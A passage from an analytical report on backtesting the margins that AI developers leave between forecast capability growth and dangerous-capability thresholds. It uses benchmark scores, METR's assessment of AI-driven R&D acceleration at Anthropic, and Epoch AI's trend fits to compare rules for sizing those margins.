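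These results also involve some hindsight, because every score before the fifth step comes from the September 2026 version of the index. An error in one score can also affect both the allowance and the gain compared with it. The September 2024 frontier is o1-mini, whose 90 percent interval runs from 133.0 to 138.0. If its score were 138.0, the twelve-month allowance for the next step would rise from 5.2 to 5.9 and the gain would fall from 6.0 to 4.7, so the miss would disappear.

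### Moving the start date

The choice of mid-March is arbitrary, so the next table repeats the calculation for four steps from each of six start dates, always on the 15th of the month.

| First step starts | Gains in the four steps | Misses, whole history | Misses, last twelve months | Misses, whole history plus scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10.1, 6.0, 7.3, 8.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2024 | 9.0, 8.0, 5.7, 8.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
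| May 2024 | 7.8, 10.4, 3.2, 11.4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| June 2024 | 7.8, 10.9, 7.6, 7.4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| July 2024 | 12.7, 4.8, 7.6, 7.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| August 2024 | 12.7, 7.3, 6.2, 6.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The twelve-month rule misses three steps out of four if the count starts in March, but only one if it starts in August. A developer could therefore defend the rule, or a critic could attack it, by choosing the start month, even with the same models and scores.

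A few days can move a jump from one step to another. OpenAI released o1 on December 17, 2024. With a June start, the second step begins on December 15, so o1's gain falls into that step and the twelve-month rule misses it. With a July start, o1 falls into the first step, and the rule covers the second. The same effect appears a year later with a May start. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro three days after the third step ended, so the gain is only 3.2 points in that step and 11.4 in the next.

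The six rows divide up mostly the same releases, so they are not six independent tests, but they show which conclusions depend on the start date. The whole-history rule does badly from every start date. All three rules miss the first step every time, and that step always includes the first reasoning models, which agrees with the separate calculation for o1. The twelve-month rule's record varies too much with the start date to judge whether the rule works.

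### The size of a miss

A count gives every miss the same weight, whatever its size. With a March start, the twelve-month rule falls short three times, by 10.0, 0.8 and 1.9 points. At 14 points a year, these shortfalls equal about eight and a half months, three weeks and seven weeks of growth. A developer can postpone a release if its safeguards are three weeks behind, but if they are eight months behind, it has to choose between a long pause and releasing a model without them.

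Banking regulators recognise the same problem. The Basel Committee still requires banks to backtest value-at-risk, but the models that determine a bank's capital now use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Two banks with five exceptions each can differ greatly on that measure.

An allowance can also be too large, and a score called quantile loss penalises both errors. For an allowance meant to cover 95 percent of jumps, it adds 0.95 for each point of shortfall and 0.05 for each point of unused allowance, so a one-point shortfall adds as much as 19 unused points. Lower scores are better. Over the five steps from March 2024, the whole-history rule scores 19.6, the twelve-month rule 12.1 and the rule with scatter 10.2.

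The first step accounts for most of the last two totals. Without it, the scores are 10.1, 2.6 and 1.1. The ranking stays the same, but the rule with scatter goes from slightly better than the twelve-month rule to more than twice as good. Measuring shortfalls uses more of the information in a short record than counting misses does, but it lets a single jump dominate the result.

The 19-to-1 ratio is also a policy choice. It follows from the 95 percent target, and a developer more concerned about unnecessary safeguards would choose a lower target and a smaller allowance.

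### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Published forecasts offer a few more cases, some too high and others too low. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the 50 percent time horizon of frontier models on software tasks at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the median because growth might have sped up.

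In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra's 80th percentile, used as an allowance, would have reserved 3 doublings for all of 2026, from 5 hours to 40. Opus 4.6 used 1.3 of them only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The new guess of 100 hours is 4.3 doublings from the same 5-hour start.

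Scoring this as a miss is not straightforward because the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean the frontier had hardly moved, while the upper end would mean the model had already exceeded the allowance for the whole year. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Cotra doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year. The revision therefore rests partly on other evidence, such as AI agents writing a web browser or a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

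*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. When its authors graded their 2025 predictions, they found that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. An allowance based on the scenario would have been about one and a half times as large as necessary.

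The largest clear error concerned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent. Used as an allowance, the forecast would have reserved 13 percentage points for a gain of 2.5. The financial predictions were harder to judge because OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than in the scenario.

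The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged within each category first, then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. A developer that counts seven related forecasts as separate results overstates how much independent evidence it has, as does one that counts o3 and o3-pro as two jumps.

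For time horizons, the grade depends on which forecast counts as the original. Progress on METR's 80 percent horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of the model's assumptions, but the second is the right one for backtesting an allowance, because a developer reading the forecast in April 2025 would have used the published curve.

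## What a miss says about the allowance, and how to resize it

An allowance can be too small for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. Raising the assumed growth rate, for example, will help little if the real problem is that the developer tests too rarely. The table lists five explanations for a miss, the evidence that would identify each one, and the part of the calculation to change.

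| Explanation | Evidence that would single it out | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The growth rate had changed | The next several jumps also exceed the old rate | g |
| The rate was right, but progress is uneven | Later jumps return to the old rate or fall below it | s or z |
| The trend followed the wrong driver | Capability rose while the tracked input hardly moved | The scale |
| The test was saturated, or the earlier model was under-tested | A harder test, or a better test of the earlier model, changes the size of the jump | The test |
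| The gap between tests was too long | The gain per month was normal | T |

More than one explanation can apply to the same jump. The step to GPT-4 in training compute was larger than a 6x buffer mainly because of the long gap. Testing after every 4x increase would have split the step into pieces that the buffer could cover. But task length also grew much faster per month with GPT-4 than it had under the earlier trend, and a long gap can't explain that.

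Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a recent example of a long gap between releases. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on the firm's Intelligence Index. That is 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's last model above its smaller Flash class, which came out more than seven months earlier. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, so a developer that also tested its Flash models would have needed an allowance that covered a gain of 11 points and then one of 12.

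Compute-based rules hardly registered o1, which took at most about 1.2x the training compute of GPT-4o, and the clearest explanation is that they tracked the wrong driver of capability growth. Prediction loss would have done no better. OpenAI has now published its main models' loss on text and code held out from training. The original GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5, released between them, scores 24 ECI points above GPT-4, and a developer that measured its growth by prediction loss would have seen almost none of that gain.

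Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI links losses below 0.8 to major new abilities in hacking and mathematics. So a developer that stopped tracking loss after o1 and watched only reasoning training would again have been tracking the wrong driver of capability growth by 2026.

Faults in the test can make a jump look larger or smaller than it was. If the earlier model was under-tested, the jump looks too large, as with OpenAI's hacking scores from before it improved its tests in late 2024. Saturation makes the jump look too small, and it can also flatten the trend before a jump, so that the developer sets g too low.

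The size of a miss also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's index, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put it on the trend for Epoch AI's public index.

### A faster trend or one large step

When a miss occurs, a developer can't yet tell whether the growth rate has changed or capability has made a single uneven step. If it guesses wrong, it will set its next allowance too low or too high.

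Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

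Epoch AI used a walk-forward test to compare the curves, adding one model at a time. The ECI predictions started in June 2024 and the time-horizon predictions in January 2024. Before running the comparison, Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure. It also checked whether the result held when it removed single models or short stretches of data, and when it used different selections of models, such as only record-setters or only the main numbered releases of three large developers.

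The evidence of acceleration was strong on the ECI, time horizons and the maths index. Two separate lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level than other models and then improving about two to three times as fast. Several upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the results don't establish a precise growth rate. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. This may be because developers didn't train their models for its unusual restrictions, but the benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

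For o1, both explanations are right, because reasoning training produced a large jump and a faster trend after it. The six-month record supports this. In the three periods that began after o1's release, the frontier gained 7.3, 8.6 and about 6.5 points, when the rate before o1 predicted 1.5. Three such gains in a row would be very unlikely to come from random variation around the old rate.

This explains the miss in hindsight, but nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, because none had been released. Epoch AI also ranked the curves by average error, whereas an allowance fails on the rare large underestimate. The curve with the lowest average error may not be the best at avoiding large underestimates.

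The result is also hard to apply to dangerous abilities, because all three accelerating measures lean towards programming and maths, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Laboratory biology is one such task, whereas exploit building is closer to programming because the exploit either runs or fails.

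### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026

The evidence for Mythos Preview is more mixed. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the main findings quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

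Overall, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

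The 1.9x figure could reflect a faster trend, a large step, or both, because the year it covers includes Mythos Preview. Anthropic's old trend was 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is 25.8. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points over the old trend accounts for nearly half of the extra 12.2. Without that lead, growth would still have been about 1.5 times the old rate. But at the bottom of METR's interval, where growth is 1.5 times the old rate, subtracting the lead reduces it to 1.07 times, or almost no change. These estimates are rough because METR's baseline ends in October 2025 and Anthropic's trend line runs to February 2026.

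Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models that outsiders have never used. METR's data included three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding unreleased models raised Anthropic's previously published estimate from 1.7x to 1.9x. Zvi argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate afterwards, but that the internal models rule this out. A backtest on public releases can therefore be months late in detecting a change of rate. A developer has no reason to be this late, because it can include every internal model in its own backtest.

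Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and revealing them would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

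Mother Jones describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, and the co-author declined. METR itself disclosed the offer, and it accepts no payment from AI developers.

METR also gives reasons why 1.9x may be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that software can grade, not to messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, that models perform far worse on real research work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. If so, an allowance in benchmark points will tend to be larger than the growth in practical ability requires.

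METR also cautions, more importantly for an allowance, that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal, and the old growth rate was too low even before anything changed.

OpenAI found a much smaller change in its own models. Their scores on its internal version of the ECI have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. Both figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com about a research report that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original. Switching from one rate to the other would change a six-month allowance by only 1.2 points.

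That modest change came despite heavy use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. So a developer can't simply convert a rise in automation into a higher g.

Google DeepMind reported steady progress in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had climbed at a constant pace. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. That explanation may already be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), from The News International,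 quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, as saying that AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in recent gains.

If extra compute did lift Argon above the trend, developers can prepare for that kind of miss. A company knows its compute plans months ahead, so it can enlarge the allowance before training starts. Faster research is harder to plan for. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, and recommended better staff surveys and other sources of evidence.

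Anthropic's rate has probably increased, but by less than 1.9x if the step to Mythos Preview is excluded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported little or no comparable change in their own indices, so correcting g for the whole industry would be a mistake. For Anthropic, the allowance for six months of trend growth is 6.8 points at the old rate and 12.9 points at 1.9 times that rate, with a range of 10 to 19 points based on METR's interval.

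### What past data can say about new methods

A sceptic could object that past data are the wrong basis for an allowance, because the largest misses come from new training methods, and data from before a method existed contain no information about how much it will add. The ECI scores of June 2024 included no reasoning models, so a developer could not have used them to predict the 13.9-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, however carefully it fitted them.

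The difficulty may arise even without a new method. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more abilities to appear as loss falls to around 0.7, and says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

A backtest can show that an allowance is too small, whatever caused the jump, although the objection is right that past data can't prove one large enough. Before o1, gains had scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. o1 exceeded the seven-month trend by about 12 points, or seven standard deviations. Even with the correction for a small sample, a jump that large would happen only about 0.3 percent of the time if the assumptions behind the allowance were true. If o1 drew attention because it was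 the most extreme of ten independent jumps, the probability is still only about 3 percent. These low probabilities are good reason to reject the allowance of 4.3 points, which includes scatter.

The result is only a lower bound. It shows that an allowance of 4.3 points is too small, but it does not show that 14 points would cover the next new method. Replacing the calculation with expert judgement would not avoid this problem, because experts in June 2024 had no experience of reasoning models' growth either. An unstated allowance is also harder to reject when it fails.

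### Larger allowances on the two cases

The next table applies four ways of enlarging a six-month allowance to o1 and Mythos Preview. The June 2024 figures use the frontier's record from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the March 2026 figures use the later six-month record. The last column assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's, which is plausible because the two indices grow at similar rates, but unproven.

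| Rule | Allowance, June 2024 | o1 (jump of 13.9) | Allowance, March 2026 | Mythos Preview (jump of 8.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth since GPT-4 | 1.5 | Short by 12.4 | 5.4 | Short by 2.7 |
| The same, plus scatter with z = 3 | 6.6 | Short by 7.3 | 18.2 | Covered |
| Growth over the last twelve months | 1.9 | Short by 12.0 | 7.9 | Short by 0.2 |
| Largest past jump | 13 | Short by 0.9 | 13.9 | Covered |
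| Average growth, doubled after each miss | 1.5 | Short by 12.4 | 9.7 | Covered |

The shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.9 are well within the error of the scores, so they could easily be passes.

If gains followed a normal distribution, a scatter term with z = 3 would cover 99.9 percent of jumps. It still fails badly on o1, because quiet years produce a standard deviation so small that tripling it is not enough. By 2026, the jumps from reasoning models have inflated the standard deviation, and the allowance is 18.2 points, or about sixteen months of growth at 14 points a year. The developer would have to put safeguards in place more than a year before the trend reached the threshold, and for every model, including ordinary ones.

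A slope from recent data is the least wasteful of these rules, since it adds little when progress is slow. It suits a lasting change in the growth rate, but only after the change has shown up in the data. Shortening the window helps somewhat, but the frontier's growth between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extended to six months, gives between 5 and 6 points, less than half of the step to o1. In hacking, Mythos Preview far exceeded even AISI's newer, faster trend.

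A short window risks extrapolating a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, or 1.66 doublings in six months, but suggests that models' heavier use of computing power while answering may be raising the rate temporarily. For Anthropic's released models, a slope that included the jump to Mythos Preview would have set an allowance of 11 or 12 points for the next six months, but the models released over the following five months gained about 5.

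An allowance equal to the largest past jump comes closest to covering o1, and it doesn't assume that jumps are normally distributed. If past and future jumps come in random order, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest, where n is the number of jumps on record. Nineteen past jumps would therefore give 95 percent coverage. But there were far fewer frontier jumps on record in 2024, and a new training method breaks the assumption of random order. The size of this allowance also depends on which version of GPT-3.5 is the baseline for GPT-4's jump.

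An allowance of 13 points equalled about four years of growth at the pace before o1, so a developer using it would have triggered its safeguards very early. With a threshold of 141 points, the alarm would have been set at 128, and GPT-4o, which scored 128.8, would have set it off in May 2024, when the trend put the threshold four years away. o1 passed 141 seven months later, but until then most people would have called the early alarm wasteful. With a threshold of 139, GPT-4 would have set off the alarm 21 months before o1 reached the threshold. By 2026, a similar allowance of 13.9 points equals only about one year of growth, so it triggers safeguards much less far in advance.

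### A rule that grows after each miss

Banks face a penalty of this kind when regulators raise their capital multiplier as exceptions accumulate. A growth allowance can work similarly. After a miss, the developer doubles the multiplier on its allowance, and after each covered jump it lowers the multiplier slightly. The size of the reduction follows from the target. For 95 percent coverage, one miss should balance 19 covered jumps:

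2 × d¹⁹ = 1, so d ≈ 0.964

Each covered jump therefore lowers the multiplier by about 3.6 percent.

The average-growth rule missed all five six-month steps from March 2024. With this adjustment, it misses only the first. The next four allowances are 7.0, 7.9, 8.9 and 9.7 points, against gains of 6.0, 7.3, 8.6 and about 6.5. The rule with a scatter term of z = 1.64 also missed once, but its allowances were larger, at 12 to 13 points.

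This result is partly luck. One of the covered steps was within the allowance by only 0.3 points, and if the multiplier rose by half after a miss instead of doubling, the second step would also be a miss. The rule also can't prevent the first miss. A developer that tested o1-preview would have missed that step and then had an allowance of about 7 points for the further 6.9-point gain to o1, while a developer that tested only the full o1 would have had no earlier miss to prompt a larger allowance.

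The drawback of the rule is that, after one miss, the multiplier needs 19 covered jumps to return to its old level, which takes nine and a half years if jumps are six months apart. Reducing the multiplier faster would shorten that time but also lower the coverage. The rule also gives a developer a reason to dispute whether a jump was a miss, so someone has to set the test and the starting model beforehand.

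### Testing more often, and after a change of method

A developer can shrink the jumps by testing more often, instead of enlarging the allowance. Testing o1-preview as well as o1 replaces one jump of 13.9 points with two of about 7. But if the developer also recalculates its allowance for a three-month interval, the allowance falls from 4.3 to 3.5 points, and the first jump is still twice the allowance.

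An extra test would have worked better for Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the final version was about nine months of normal growth ahead of Opus 4.6, if Opus 4.6 was on the trend. The early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5, roughly five months ahead of Opus 4.6, so testing it would have split the jump into steps of about five and four months. An allowance of six months of growth covers both steps. Without a scatter term, the formula gives an allowance of only one or two months for frequent tests, which is too small for either step. Testing more often therefore helps most when the developer keeps the larger allowance.

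Frequent testing takes staff time away from thorough testing, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each round near the alarm threshold has an independent 5 percent chance of triggering the alarm by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10 percent with two rounds and 19 percent with four.

A more selective version of the same remedy is to run a fresh test whenever the training method changes. This would have applied to o1 and to Minerva, Google's maths model, neither of which used enough extra compute to trigger a 2x or 4x rule. Instead of forecasting how much the new method will add, the developer could first try it on a small model, compare the result with the same model trained the old way, and then test the large model at several points during training. The small trial may understate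 the gain, since some abilities appear only in larger models, but the trend it would replace contains no information about the new method.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. Developers adjust their methods constantly, and testing after every adjustment would cost more than testing quarterly. Even the shift to reasoning models didn't happen at one clear point. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer thinking and written-out reasoning all spread over the same few months.

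It is also unclear whether such a rule would have required an extra test of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic has withheld details of what sped up its progress. A regulator could check from public dates whether a company had tested every three months, but would need the training records to know whether it had skipped a test after a change of method.
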